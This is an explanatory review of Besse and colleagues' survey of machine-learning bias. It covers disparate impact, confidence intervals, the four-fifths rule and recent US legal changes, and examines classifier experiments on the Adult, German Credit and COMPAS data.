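# The survey of machine learning bias through statistical parity by Besse, del Barrio, Gordaliza, Loubes and Risser

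## The paper and its measure of bias

In *A Survey of Bias in Machine Learning Through the Prism of Statistical Parity* (2022), the statisticians Philippe Besse, Eustasio del Barrio, Paula Gordaliza, Jean-Michel Loubes and Laurent Risser, who work in Toulouse and Valladolid, study how far automated decisions favour one group of people over another. A classifier makes these decisions by applying a rule, learned by a computer from past records, to a person's characteristics to give a yes-or-no answer, such as whether to grant a loan. The statisticians measure a classifier's bias by comparing how often two groups get the favourable answer, calculate a margin of error for the comparison, and test some simple remedies on US census data.

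The work began as a shorter 2018 preprint by Besse, del Barrio and colleagues, *Confidence Intervals for Testing Disparate Impact in Fair Learning*. They objected that researchers often reported fairness measures without accounting for sampling error, and they derived confidence intervals for several of those measures. Risser joined them for a longer version, which the five posted on arXiv in March 2020 and revised in April. They moved the derivation to an appendix and devoted the main text to a study of the Adult data, which contains records of 48,842 people from a 1994 US census source. A classifier uses these records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The article appeared online in *The American Statistician* on 25 August 2021 and in print in 2022 (volume 76, issue 2, pages 188–198).

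The printed version drops "for the Adult Data Set" from the end of the arXiv title and, more importantly, narrows a claim in the abstract. The 2020 abstract states that some intuitive methods of removing bias "are ineffective"; the printed abstract adds "with respect to the statistical parity criterion", that is, by the standard of equal rates of favourable decisions. The experiments in the 2020 version include two such methods. One is to delete the sensitive attribute, meaning the characteristic, such as gender, on which decisions should not depend. The other is to change only a person's gender in the record and test whether the decision changes. Neither does much to reduce the gap between men's and women's rates. Yet a classifier that never uses gender meets one respectable idea of fairness, and a classifier that passes the test meets another, that two people who differ only in gender should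 get the same decision. A reader could take the first abstract as a rejection of the methods altogether. The printed abstract limits the claim to statistical parity, so even someone who rejects that criterion as a measure of fairness can accept the claim.

The word "survey" may also mislead, because Besse and colleagues wrote something closer to a tutorial, with one main dataset, one main measure and four standard types of classifier. Readers can see whether a remedy changes the measured bias, but most of the findings come from a single dataset. *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning*, by Mehrabi, Morstatter and colleagues, is a survey in the usual sense and the better choice for an overview. It lists some twenty kinds of bias, from historical bias (data that faithfully record an unequal world) to the effects of how a web page ranks its results, and then sorts the definitions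 of fairness that other researchers have proposed. Later work has taken up the statistical part of Besse and colleagues' paper more than the case study. *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (2022), an overview, includes the 2018 confidence interval and offers resampling the data as an alternative.

### Statistical parity and disparate impact

Write $S$ for the sensitive attribute, with $S=0$ for the group at risk of discrimination and $S=1$ for the other group. Write $X$ for the characteristics that the classifier uses and $g(X)$ for its decision, where 1 is favourable. Statistical parity is the condition that a favourable decision is equally likely in both groups:

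$$P(g(X)=1 \mid S=0) = P(g(X)=1 \mid S=1).$$

Real classifiers almost never satisfy this exactly, so the useful question is how far they miss. The disparate impact, or DI, is the first of these probabilities divided by the second:

$$DI(g) = \frac{P(g(X)=1 \mid S=0)}{P(g(X)=1 \mid S=1)}.$$

A DI of 1 means parity. The name "disparate impact" is awkward because a higher DI means less disparity, and because American lawyers use the same term for a legal doctrine, discussed below. If the sensitive attribute has more than two values, Besse and colleagues suggest running several comparisons, each with its own less favoured group.

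Suppose 100 women and 200 men apply to a bank for loans, and the bank's classifier approves 31 of the women and 104 of the men. The approval rates are 31% and 52%, so DI is 0.31/0.52, or about 0.60. In 2018 the authors paraphrased a DI of 0.8 as four successes in the minority for every five in the majority, but DI compares rates, so this holds only when the groups are the same size. In this example, the paraphrase would require about 83 approvals among the 100 women, but 42 are enough to reach a DI of 0.8.

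The same ratio can be computed for the data from which the classifier learned. Let $Y$ be the true outcome, with $Y=1$ for the good one; then $DI(Y)$ is $P(Y=1 \mid S=0)$ divided by $P(Y=1 \mid S=1)$. If 30 of the 100 women and 120 of the 200 men would repay, the DI of the outcomes is 0.30/0.60, or 0.5. Comparing this with the classifier's DI shows whether the classifier narrows, copies or widens the disparity in its data. This imaginary bank's classifier narrows it slightly. Most of the classifiers that the authors trained on the Adult data widened it.

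In the Adult data, the "favourable decision" is a prediction that someone earns over $50,000. No bank or employer used it to grant or refuse anything. That is harmless in a tutorial, but it makes the case for equal rates harder to judge than it would be for actual loans or jobs.

### Equality of odds, and why the criteria conflict

Unlike statistical parity, equality of odds uses the true outcome $Y$. It requires the classifier's error rates, given $Y$, to be the same in both groups. Women and men who would repay must get loans at the same rate, and women and men who would default must be refused at the same rate. The bank's classifier meets this condition exactly.

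| | Women (100) | Men (200) |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 30 | 120 |
| Would repay and get a loan | 24 (80%) | 96 (80%) |
| Would default | 70 | 80 |
| Would default and get a loan | 7 (10%) | 8 (10%) |
| Approval rate | 31% | 52% |
| Share of approved who would repay | 77% | 92% |

So a classifier can treat repayers alike and defaulters alike and still have a DI of 0.60. Nor is this a quirk of the numbers. Let $t$ be the share of repayers whom the bank approves, $f$ the share of defaulters whom it approves, and $r_0$ and $r_1$ the true repayment rates of the two groups. If $t$ and $f$ are the same for both groups, the approval rates differ by

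$$(t-f)(r_1-r_0),$$

which here is 0.7 × 0.3, or 21 percentage points. The gap closes only if the groups repay at the same rate or if $t=f$. In the second case the bank approves defaulters as readily as repayers, and its classifier is worth no more than a coin. (Besse and colleagues use the coin as an example themselves: its decisions are perfectly fair and entirely pointless.) Whenever the true rates differ, then, an informative classifier has to give up one criterion or the other.

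The bank could reach parity, a DI of 1, by raising the women's approval rate to 52%, which means approving 21 more women. At most six of them would repay, because the bank had turned down only six women who would have repaid, so at least 15 would default. The bank would then be lending to at least 31% of the women who default, compared with 10% of the men who default. It could also reach parity by cutting the men's approval rate to 31%, which means refusing at least 34 men who would have repaid.

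The last row of the table shows a further conflict. An approved man is more likely to repay than an approved woman, so approval does not mean the same thing in the two groups. *Fairness, explainability, paradoxes and bias* (Saporta, 2022) illustrates this with the best-known dispute in the field. American courts use a program called COMPAS to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who were not rearrested, black defendants were twice as likely as others to have been wrongly rated high-risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high-risk rating predicted rearrest about equally well whatever the defendant's race. Both statements were true, but they rest on definitions of fairness that no score can satisfy together, except in special cases such as when the groups have equal reoffending rates and score distributions.

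### Objections to statistical parity

Most objections to parity start from the fact that it ignores $Y$. Saporta points out that approving loans at the same rate for every age group does not make the groups repay at the same rate. Equal rates can also be unfair to individuals. If many unqualified men join a pool of job applicants, the share of men who get hired falls, and the employer must then hire fewer qualified women to maintain parity.

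A low DI does not establish discrimination either. Saporta argues that one would first have to control for every other difference between the groups, and he thinks it difficult or even impossible to know that none has been missed. Mehrabi and colleagues recount a famous case in which graduate programmes at Berkeley appeared to admit a smaller fraction of women than of men. When analysts looked at each department separately, women did as well as men and sometimes slightly better. Women had tended to apply to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. A DI for the whole university would have shown a disparity that the departments' decisions did not produce.

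Another worry is that one can satisfy parity by favouring the wrong people. Besse and colleagues raised this objection themselves in 2018, writing that it is easy to achieve parity by "flipping the labels of an arbitrary set of individuals" in the protected group. In the bank example, six of the 69 women refused would have repaid. If the bank draws its 21 extra women from the 69 by lot, about two of them will repay and 19 will default. DI is then exactly 1, the same as if the bank had searched as carefully as possible for the women who would repay.

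In the 2020 version, Besse and his co-authors note that there are many other definitions of fairness and no mathematical or legal consensus on which is best. In 2018 they had said that they aimed to promote confidence intervals, not to defend any criterion. This is a fair statement of scope, and Saporta agrees that choosing a measure is an ethical decision rather than a statistical one. But it is a limited defence of parity, since the lack of consensus is as much a reason to report several measures as to concentrate on one.

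A better defence of DI is that equality of odds treats the recorded outcomes as correct. A classifier that reproduced the incomes in the Adult data perfectly would satisfy equality of odds, and would also reproduce the whole gap between women's and men's incomes. Anyone who thinks discrimination partly caused that gap will want a measure that does not count reproducing it as fair. Saporta also notes, as a difficulty for the rival measures, that the true outcome is often unobservable. Nobody learns, for example, whether a refused borrower would have repaid. DI needs only the decisions and the groups, so an outsider can compute it even when error rates are unavailable. It works well for flagging possible bias, but judging whether a flagged disparity is unfair requires other evidence.

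### The four-fifths rule

The paper treats a DI below 0.8 as a cause for concern, a threshold taken from American employment practice. A panel that California's Fair Employment Practice Commission assembled in 1971 drew up the rule, and in 1978 four federal bodies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), adopted it in their joint Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the guidelines, agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller gap can also count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count when the numbers are small.

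This is a screening guideline, not the legal test. The doctrine of disparate impact, which the Supreme Court read into Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act, in 1971, makes an employer liable for practices that are neutral in form but fall more harshly on one group. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel sets out the statutory test in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The complaining party must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer may answer that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The complaining party can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact. A ratio of selection rates is relevant only to the first step, and it does not identify which practice caused the disparity. Ogletree, an employment law firm,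 describes adverse-impact analysis as a statistical method, not a theory of discrimination.

Besse and colleagues claimed too much in 2018 when they wrote that the ratio should exceed 0.8 "to guarantee no discriminate impact". A ratio above or below 0.8 does not establish whether there is discriminatory impact. The rule also concerns selection by an employer, so it applies to incomes in a census extract only by analogy.

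Since the paper appeared, the federal government has turned against disparate-impact liability. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, and Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) quotes the order's aim of eliminating such liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". That December the Justice Department issued a rule that, according to CBS News' *DOJ finds EEOC violated civil rights laws with guidelines that pressured employers*, effectively ended disparate-impact liability under Title VI, which covers federally funded programmes. On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects without regard to an employer's likely intent. The Office's main concern is that nearly every hiring practice has a worse effect on some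 group, so employers who fear liability for unequal outcomes will adjust those outcomes by race. This concern bears directly on one remedy that the paper tests, a lower threshold for women. The opinion leaves room for statistics as evidence of intentional discrimination.

Former leaders of the equal employment agencies dispute this reading. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, they argue that the Supreme Court has for years treated the bans on unequal treatment and unequal impact as compatible, and that the Justice Department relies on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined.

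Other agencies have followed the Justice Department. The government's personnel office, OPM, removed references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations in July 2026. Appel (2026), in *FTC pares back disparate impact*, reported the Federal Trade Commission's retreat in August. According to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*, the commission now holds that it lacks authority over cases without discriminatory intent. The EEOC voted in late October to withdraw its guidance on applicants' criminal records.

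The EEOC's agenda, as National Law Review describes it, projected a final rule in November 2026 rescinding the interpretive parts of the guidelines, to take effect in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. By early December, news outlets had not reported a final rescission.

Title VII is still in force, however. The Justice Department's opinion does not have the force of law, as Crowell & Moring note, and employers can still face disparate-impact claims under the statute. HR Law Watch's *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny* (2026) adds that liability under state and local laws also survives. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), former EEOC chair Burrows counts this body of law among the few existing means of holding anyone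 accountable when an automated hiring system violates workers' rights.

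## Confidence intervals and tests for disparate impact

The imaginary bank approved 31 of 100 women and 104 of 200 men, so its DI was 0.60. With a different 300 applicants, the same classifier would probably have produced a somewhat different ratio. DI compares two probabilities that a sample only estimates, so an estimate may fall above or below a threshold such as 0.8 by chance. Psychologists who study hiring have long known this. Roth, Bobko and Switzer simulated hiring decisions in *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact* (2006) and found that the four-fifths rule often indicated adverse impact even when the underlying groups did not differ. Many of these false alarms disappeared when they also required the gap to be statistically significant.

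Besse and colleagues compute a 95% confidence interval for the ratio. A method for computing such intervals works if about 95% of them, over many repeated samples, contain the true DI. For the bank, the interval runs from 0.40 to 0.79, so the 300 applications are consistent with the bank approving women at anywhere from less than half the men's rate to nearly four-fifths of it.

### Deriving the interval

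Suppose that $n$ people come independently from one population. For each person, write down four numbers, each of them 1 or 0:

- 1 if the person is in group $S=0$ and gets a favourable decision;
- 1 if the person is in group $S=1$ and gets a favourable decision;
- 1 if the person is in group $S=0$;
- 1 if the person is in group $S=1$.

Call the averages of these numbers over the sample $x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4$, and their true values in the population $p_0, p_1, \pi_0, \pi_1$. The favourable rate in group $S=0$ is $x_1/x_3$ and the rate in group $S=1$ is $x_2/x_4$, so the sample DI is

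$$\frac{x_1 x_4}{x_2 x_3}.$$

By the central limit theorem, the four averages of a large sample are approximately normal around their true values, with errors that shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The errors are related (a sample with too many women has too few men), so the calculation needs covariances as well as variances. For two events $A$ and $B$, the covariance of their 0-or-1 indicators is $P(A \text{ and } B) - P(A)P(B)$. Nobody belongs to both groups, for example, so the covariance of the first two indicators is $0 - p_0p_1$. The full matrix is

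$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} p_0(1-p_0) & -p_0p_1 & p_0\pi_1 & -p_0\pi_1 \\ -p_0p_1 & p_1(1-p_1) & -p_1\pi_0 & p_1\pi_0 \\ p_0\pi_1 & -p_1\pi_0 & \pi_0\pi_1 & -\pi_0\pi_1 \\ -p_0\pi_1 & p_1\pi_0 & -\pi_0\pi_1 & \pi_0\pi_1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The remaining step is to get from the four averages to their ratio, and here Besse and colleagues use the delta method. A smooth curve looks almost straight close up, and in a large sample the averages stay close to their true values. One can therefore replace the ratio with its straight-line approximation at those values. The slopes of $x_1x_4/(x_2x_3)$ there are

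$$\nabla = DI \times \left(\frac{1}{p_0},\; -\frac{1}{p_1},\; -\frac{1}{\pi_0},\; \frac{1}{\pi_1}\right).$$

A weighted sum of normal errors is itself normal, so the sample DI is approximately normal too, with variance $\nabla^T \Sigma \nabla / n$. Besse and colleagues leave the result in this matrix form. Multiplied out, it becomes

$$\frac{DI^2}{n}\left(\frac{1}{p_0} - \frac{1}{\pi_0} + \frac{1}{p_1} - \frac{1}{\pi_1}\right).$$

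Now let $a$ and $b$ be the favourable rates in groups of $n_0$ and $n_1$ people. Substituting $p_0 = a\pi_0$ and $p_1 = b\pi_1$, and taking the square root, gives a standard error that fits on a pocket calculator:

$$SE = DI \times \sqrt{\frac{1-a}{a\,n_0} + \frac{1-b}{b\,n_1}}.$$

The 95% interval is the sample DI plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The number of favourable decisions in group $S=0$, which is $a\,n_0$ in the short formula, limits precision, so a large sample does not help much if that group is small or rarely receives favourable decisions.

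The same argument gives an interval for the ratio of the two groups' true positive rates. Equality of these rates is one of the two conditions for equality of odds. The formula is the same, except that $a$ and $b$ are now the true positive rates, and $n_0$ and $n_1$ count only people with a good true outcome. The bank's classifier approves 80% of repayers in each group, so the ratio is 1, with an interval of about 0.80 to 1.20.

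The 2018 and 2020 versions of the paper both contain errors in the covariance matrix for this second interval, so code based on either version needs a corrected matrix. In that theorem's notation, $p_s$ is the probability of being in group $s$ with a good outcome and a favourable decision, and $r_s$ is the probability of being in group $s$ with a good outcome. Both versions print $-p_0r_1$ for the covariance of the first and second indicators, which should be $-p_0p_1$, and $+p_0r_1$ for the covariance of the first and fourth, which should be $-p_0r_1$. With the printed entries, the bank's interval would run from 0.69 to 1.31, more than 1.5 times as wide as the correct one.

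### The Adult data and the bootstrap check

In the Adult data, 1,769 of 16,192 women (10.9%) and 9,918 of 32,650 men (30.4%) earn more than $50,000, so DI is 0.3597. The formula gives a standard error of 0.0086 and an interval of [0.3428, 0.3765], the same figures that Besse and colleagues report. About 88% of the variance comes from the women's term, because so few women are in the high-income group. In 2018 Besse and colleagues used only 29,825 of the records and obtained a wider interval, [0.34, 0.39].

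At either size the interval lies far below 0.8, and 0.36 is clearly a large disparity even without the theorem. The Adult data are therefore useful for checking the formula but do little to show why it is needed.

Besse and colleagues checked the confidence interval formula with the bootstrap. This method draws many new datasets at random from the existing records, allowing repeats, and calculates the disparate impact of each to see how much the ratio varies. With 1,000 such datasets they obtained an interval of [0.349, 0.385], against [0.349, 0.384] from the formula. The agreement supports both the formula's algebra and its normal approximation, at least for a dataset this large. They prefer the formula because it takes much less computing time.

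Both these intervals centre on about 0.367, but the paper's main table gives 0.360 for what should be the same quantity. Besse and colleagues do not explain the difference, which may come from using a differently cleaned copy of the data. It does not affect the comparison between the two methods, but a reader who tries to reproduce the check will probably not match the main table.

### Testing against 0.8

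Besse and colleagues also turn the interval into a test. The null hypothesis, which the test assumes until the data contradict it, is that DI is at most some level $\beta$, for example 0.8. At the usual 5% level one rejects it if

$$\frac{\text{sample } DI - 0.8}{SE} \geq 1.645.$$

(Both versions of the paper misstate this rule in the last line by putting the condition on a probability instead of on the statistic.) Rejection is evidence that the true DI is above 0.8, meaning that the classifier passes. Failure to reject may only mean that the sample was small, so it is not evidence of discrimination. Whoever wants to use the classifier therefore bears the burden of proof.

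American law instead puts the initial burden of proof on the plaintiff, so the matching statistical test would have DI ≥ 0.8 as its null hypothesis and DI < 0.8 as the alternative.

The choice matters a great deal in small samples. If the bank's approvals among men stay at 104 out of 200, then 33 or fewer approvals among the 100 women would show at the 5% level that DI is below 0.8. Showing that DI is above 0.8 would take at least 52, which is exact parity in the sample. Any number from 34 to 51 would establish neither. The 42 approvals that satisfy the four-fifths rule would therefore fall 10 short of what the bank needs to show that DI is above 0.8.

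### German Credit and COMPAS

Besse and colleagues apply the interval to two other well-known datasets. The first, German Credit, contains 1,000 borrowers from a bank in southern Germany. When they compare the borrowers by origin, they find a DI of 0.77 with an interval of [0.68, 0.87]. They conclude that the ratio is not significantly below 0.8, so the data cannot show discrimination by the bank. This is statistically correct, but their test does not reject a DI of 0.8 or less either, because the lower limit is 0.68. The data therefore do not show that the bank passes.

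More seriously, the example appears to have the groups the wrong way round. A code table from Universität Hamburg's *Datei Kredit.sav, Variablenbeschreibung und Umkodierungen* gives foreign workers as 4.71% of the 700 good credits and 1.33% of the 300 bad ones. So 33 of the 37 foreign workers (89%) had good credits, against 667 of the other 963 borrowers (69%). The formula reproduces the published ratio (apart from rounding) and the published interval only if the other 963 borrowers are treated as the group at risk. Treating the foreign workers as that group gives a DI of 1.29, with an interval of [1.13, 1.44].

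The error probably comes from the data file that most researchers used. According to UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), which provides a corrected version, the old file "suffers from severe errors in the coding information". Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, report that the old file reverses the coding of the foreign-worker variable. They also found that German Credit was the third most popular dataset in fairness research.

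Even with the labels corrected, the ratio would not measure discrimination by the bank, because the data record whether borrowers kept to their loan contracts, and all of them had already received loans. Bad credits are also heavily oversampled. If 5% of the bank's loans had gone bad instead of the sample's 30%, the published ratio of 0.77 would have been about 0.96. A confidence interval accounts for random sampling error but does not correct for a mislabelled group or an unrepresentative sample.

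The second dataset contains 7,214 defendants whom the COMPAS program had scored for their risk of reoffending. Besse and colleagues compare white defendants with all others and report a DI of 0.76, [0.72, 0.81], for what the defendants actually did, and 0.71, [0.68, 0.74], for the score. They describe the level of discrimination as low. That description does not fit the score by the 0.8 standard, since the score's whole interval lies below the threshold. The interval for what the defendants actually did includes 0.8, so that DI could be on either side of the threshold.

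The score may widen the disparity in the outcomes even though the two intervals overlap. *Statistical Approaches for Assessing Disparate Impact in Fair Housing Cases* (2023) describes a policy that affects 60% of a sample of 200 people in one group and 48% of 257 in another. The separate 95% intervals for the two rates overlap, yet a direct test finds a significant difference. In the COMPAS case, the two ratios also come from the same defendants, so their errors are correlated. A better method would be to resample the defendants and calculate both ratios each time.

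Besse and colleagues do not state which outcome they count as favourable. This affects the result because the ratio of refusal rates is not the inverse of the ratio of approval rates. At the bank, men's approval rate is 1.68 times women's, but women's refusal rate is only 1.44 times men's. *Statistical Approaches* cites an employment test that 98.60% of minority applicants and 99.95% of white applicants passed. The pass rates easily satisfy the four-fifths rule, although minority applicants failed 28 times as often as white applicants.

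For the COMPAS error rates, Besse and colleagues report a ratio of 0.6 (confidence interval [0.54, 0.65]) for true positives and 3.38 ([2.46, 4.3]) for true negatives. They take both as clear evidence of unequal treatment. The second figure needs more explanation than they give it. No rate can exceed 100%, so a ratio of 3.38 would mean that one group's true negative rate was below 30%.

### Earlier intervals for the same ratio

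Besse and colleagues present their result as an exact central limit theorem for fairness measures. The mathematics is sound, but the formula is the standard one for a ratio of two proportions. Epidemiologists call this quantity the risk ratio and have long used it to compare, for example, death rates among people who were and were not exposed to a chemical. In 1978, Katz and colleagues compared methods for calculating its confidence limits.

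The idea of applying such an interval to hiring was not new either. Morris and Lobsenz proposed one in 2000, based on the logarithm of the ratio:

$$DI \times \exp\left(\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{1-a}{a\,n_0} + \frac{1-b}{b\,n_1}}\right).$$

De Corte and Lievens, in *The Risk of Adverse Impact in Selections Based on a Test*, derived the exact distribution of the disparate impact ratio for one special case, where an employer hires the top scorers on a test and knows how far the groups' scores differ.

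Besse and colleagues cite Morris and Lobsenz, but claim that their own interval, unlike the earlier one, "does not rely on Gaussian approximation". This cannot be right, because they prove that the estimate approaches a normal (Gaussian) distribution as the sample grows, and their interval uses the normal distribution's critical value of 1.96. They do not assume that the individual decisions are normally distributed, but neither does the logarithmic method. They do deserve credit for bringing the interval to machine learning.

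In large samples the choice between the two intervals hardly matters, and for the Adult data they agree to three decimal places. For the bank, however, the logarithmic interval is [0.43, 0.82], which includes 0.8, while Besse and colleagues' interval ends at 0.79. *Statistical Approaches* recommends the direct ratio for most samples and the logarithm for samples of roughly 50 people or fewer, where the direct ratio is erratic. The evidence comes from 1,500 comparisons of household incomes across the American states. The logarithmic method contradicted the ordinary test for a difference between two rates in 21 of them, all with samples of 10 to 52 households, and the direct method never did. Agreement with another approximate test doesn't establish accuracy, though, and the article acknowledges that nobody has properly compared the accuracy of the two ratio methods at different sample sizes.

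Both ratio methods have an advantage over the difference test that courts and agencies commonly use. That test can only check whether the rates are equal (DI = 1), so practitioners look at the sample ratio separately to judge whether the gap is large enough to matter. An interval for the ratio can be used for both checks, and it accounts for sampling error, so an estimate of 0.79 is not taken as proof that the true ratio is below 0.8.

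### Limits of the interval and later methods

The confidence interval is reliable only if every category contains enough people. German Credit includes only four foreign workers with bad credit, fewer than the five that a common rule of thumb requires for the normal approximation. A better formula can fix the approximation, but the sample would still contain too little information. Collins and Morris (2008), in *Testing for adverse impact when sample size is small*, compared several significance tests and found them of limited value in small samples because they often miss real disparities.

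The formula also assumes that the records are a simple random sample. The Adult records come from a government survey that weights each person by how many Americans that person represents. Besse and colleagues found the meaning of the weights unclear, so they dropped them. Their interval therefore describes the file and only loosely describes the American population of 1994. Including weights can make a noticeable difference. When *Statistical Approaches* added survey weights to a comparison of black and white households in Washington, the ratios and their lower limits all fell.

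The confidence interval for disparate impact treats the classifier as fixed. It describes how the estimate would vary if the same classifier were applied to other people, but not how it would vary if the classifier were retrained on other data. Besse and colleagues examine that second kind of variation separately by training each model ten times on different parts of the census data.

Most later work has concentrated on small groups, which multiply when an auditor combines attributes such as race, sex and age. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, build directly on Besse and colleagues' theorem, but use the difference between two rates instead of the ratio. They sort people into four cells, by group and by decision. If each cell holds at least 30 people, they use a normal approximation like the one above. Otherwise they use a Bayesian method.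 They first treat all possible sets of cell probabilities as equally likely, then update on the observed counts. From the updated distribution they draw many sets of probabilities and calculate the difference in rates for each. The middle 95% of these differences forms the interval.

Ferrara and colleagues also work out when a group is too small for the test to be conclusive. If a classifier rejects 90% of people overall, a group needs at least 35 members, all of them rejected, before the test can find it disadvantaged. Even with no disparity, the classifier would reject all 35 with probability $0.9^{35}$, or about 2.5%, which is the limit in each direction for a two-sided 5% test. The thesis *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) includes this work and calls the range below such limits a "no-power zone".

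Ferrara and colleagues translate the four-fifths rule as a maximum difference of 20 percentage points, which is a different standard. The gap in the Adult data is 19.5 points, so the data would pass, although women reach the higher income at little more than a third of the men's rate. Ferrara and colleagues' own test checks whether the rates are exactly equal, so in large samples it flags very small gaps. With groups as large as those in the Adult data and a men's rate of 30.4%, a women's rate of 29.5% would count as a violation, even though the DI would be 0.97.

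*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) offers intervals that do not require the analyst to assume a particular distribution for the data. It separates two tasks: certifying a whole model and flagging individual groups. For flagging, the auditor sets a tolerance and flags a group only if the data show a disparity above it. For certification, the model passes if the intervals for the disparities contain zero. That second rule is hard to defend as a certificate, because the less data an auditor has, the wider the intervals and the easier it is to pass. The methods differ most sharply in what happens when data are scarce:

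| Method | Assumption until the data contradict it | Usual result with very little data |
|---|---|---|
| Besse and colleagues | DI is at most 0.8 | The classifier does not pass |
| Ferrara and colleagues | The rates are equal | No violation found |
| *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, certifying | No group has any disparity | The model is certified |
| *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, flagging | The disparity is within the tolerance | The group is not flagged |

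All of these methods analyse a fixed dataset. An outside auditor may instead have to query a company's system a few cases at a time, and will want to stop once the answer is clear. Recalculating an ordinary 95% interval after every batch raises the risk of a false alarm with each check. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) develops tests for this situation. Like Besse and colleagues' test, they allow a certain level of disparity instead of requiring exact parity.

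## What the models did with the census data, and why two common safeguards fail

Besse and colleagues present the Adult data as a stand-in for credit scoring, with a prediction of high income in place of a loan approval. The data suits this purpose because it records each person's true outcome, gender and ethnic origin. Few public datasets include all three. The CDEI, a British government body for data ethics, similarly imagined a credit card company using the same records to decide whom to target with its marketing.

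### The experiment

The file describes each person by 14 characteristics, which Besse and colleagues simplified before training any models. They dropped the survey weights, native country (which they considered redundant with ethnic origin) and the written version of education (which the file also gives as a number). They reduced ethnic origin to Caucasian or not, and added a variable for whether the person has a child. They also dropped "relationship", which they considered redundant with gender and marital status. Its values include "Husband" and "Wife". If they had kept it, deleting gender would not have hidden the gender of the people in those two categories.

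The paper also reports deleting missing data and errors, yet the women and men in its experiments add up to 48,842, the number of records in the original file. The bootstrap check, whose intervals centred on about 0.367, probably used a cleaned copy. Besse's later article, *European Compliance of AI Systems* (2022), used an extract of 45,000 people in which 11.6% of women and 31.5% of men had high incomes, a ratio of 0.368.

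Besse and colleagues then trained four classifiers:

- Logistic regression adds up weighted characteristics and converts the total into a probability.
- A decision tree asks a series of questions about a person, here at most five in a row.
- Gradient boosting builds many small trees, each of which corrects the errors of those before it.
- A neural network passes the characteristics through layers of simple units, here four.

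They tested each classifier with ten-fold cross-validation, dividing the records into ten parts, training on nine and testing on the tenth, and repeating this until every part had served once as the test. Gradient boosting was the most accurate. The neural network did worse than the others, although they worked hardest to tune its settings. Accuracy is a weak guide in this dataset, since a classifier that predicted a low income for everyone would be right 76% of the time. In his 2022 article, Besse reports 84% accuracy for logistic regression and 86% for a random forest, a classifier that averages many trees trained on random parts of the data.

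### Predictions more unequal than the data

For gender, all four classifiers produced a lower DI than the true incomes did. For ethnic origin, the DI of the true incomes is 0.60, with an interval of [0.57, 0.64], and every classifier except the decision tree produced a lower DI.

Besse and colleagues plot these results but don't give the numbers. Two companion studies of the same data, a 2018 preprint by Besse and colleagues and a 2022 article by Besse, report figures for gender, but they use a random forest instead of gradient boosting.

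| DI for gender | 2018 study | 2022 study |
|---|---|---|
| True incomes | 0.36 [0.34, 0.39] | 0.38 |
| Logistic regression | 0.25 [0.21, 0.30] | 0.25 |
| Logistic regression, gender removed | 0.27 [0.23, 0.31] | 0.27 |
| Random forest | 0.32 [0.27, 0.37] | 0.36 |
| Random forest, gender removed | 0.32 [0.28, 0.38] | – |

The studies differ in size mainly because their authors cleaned and divided the file differently. Removing records with missing entries leaves about the 45,000 people used in 2022. The 29,825 people used in 2018 are probably what remained, after cleaning, of the portion that the file's compilers set aside for training. Both studies had to test their classifiers on fewer people than this, because a fair test excludes anyone used in training. In 2022 Besse trained on 29,000 people and tested on 8,000 (9,000 according to the caption of his chart). The 2018 preprint does not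 give the size of its test set, but the width of its intervals is consistent with about 6,000 people. These smaller test sets make the classifiers' intervals roughly twice as wide as the one for the true incomes.

Logistic regression clearly widened the gap. Its 2018 interval ends at 0.30, while the interval for the true incomes begins at 0.34, and Besse again found separate intervals in 2022. The evidence on the random forest is much weaker. Its 2018 interval overlaps the one for the true incomes, and the difference of 0.04 has a standard error of about 0.03 if the two estimates are independent. A comparison that accounted for the people common to both estimates would be more sensitive and might find a real difference. The preprint states that both classifiers reinforce discrimination, but its intervals support this only for logistic regression. In 2022 Besse described the random forest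 as faithful to the bias in the data, and found that a decision tree widened the gap, but not by a statistically significant amount.

The evidence also doesn't establish that the models amplified the disparity for ethnic origin. The DI reported in 2018 was 0.60 [0.55, 0.64] for the true incomes and 0.51 [0.41, 0.60] for logistic regression, and the two intervals overlap. The 2020 conclusion that ethnic origin "does not lead to a severe bias" is still odd. It may mean that the classifiers added little to the disparity, but a DI of 0.60 is far below the paper's standard of 0.8.

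The 2020 plots cannot show which gaps are real, because the spread of ten cross-validation results is not a confidence interval. Any two of the ten training sets share eight of their nine parts, so the results are not independent.

### How a threshold widens a gap

A classifier usually estimates a probability, then gives a favourable decision if that probability exceeds 0.5. Applying this threshold can by itself widen a gap between two groups, even if the probabilities are perfectly accurate for both.

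Suppose that 40 of 100 men and 10 of 100 women have senior jobs. Regardless of gender, 60% of people in senior jobs and 10% of everyone else earn more than $50,000. Then 30 men and 15 women have high incomes, and the DI of the true incomes is 0.5. A classifier with a threshold of 0.5 treats a 60% chance as a yes and a 10% chance as a no, so it predicts a high income for everybody in a senior job and nobody else. That is 40 men and 10 women, which gives a DI of 0.25. The classifier misses nine of the 15 high-earning women, but only six of the 30 high-earning men.

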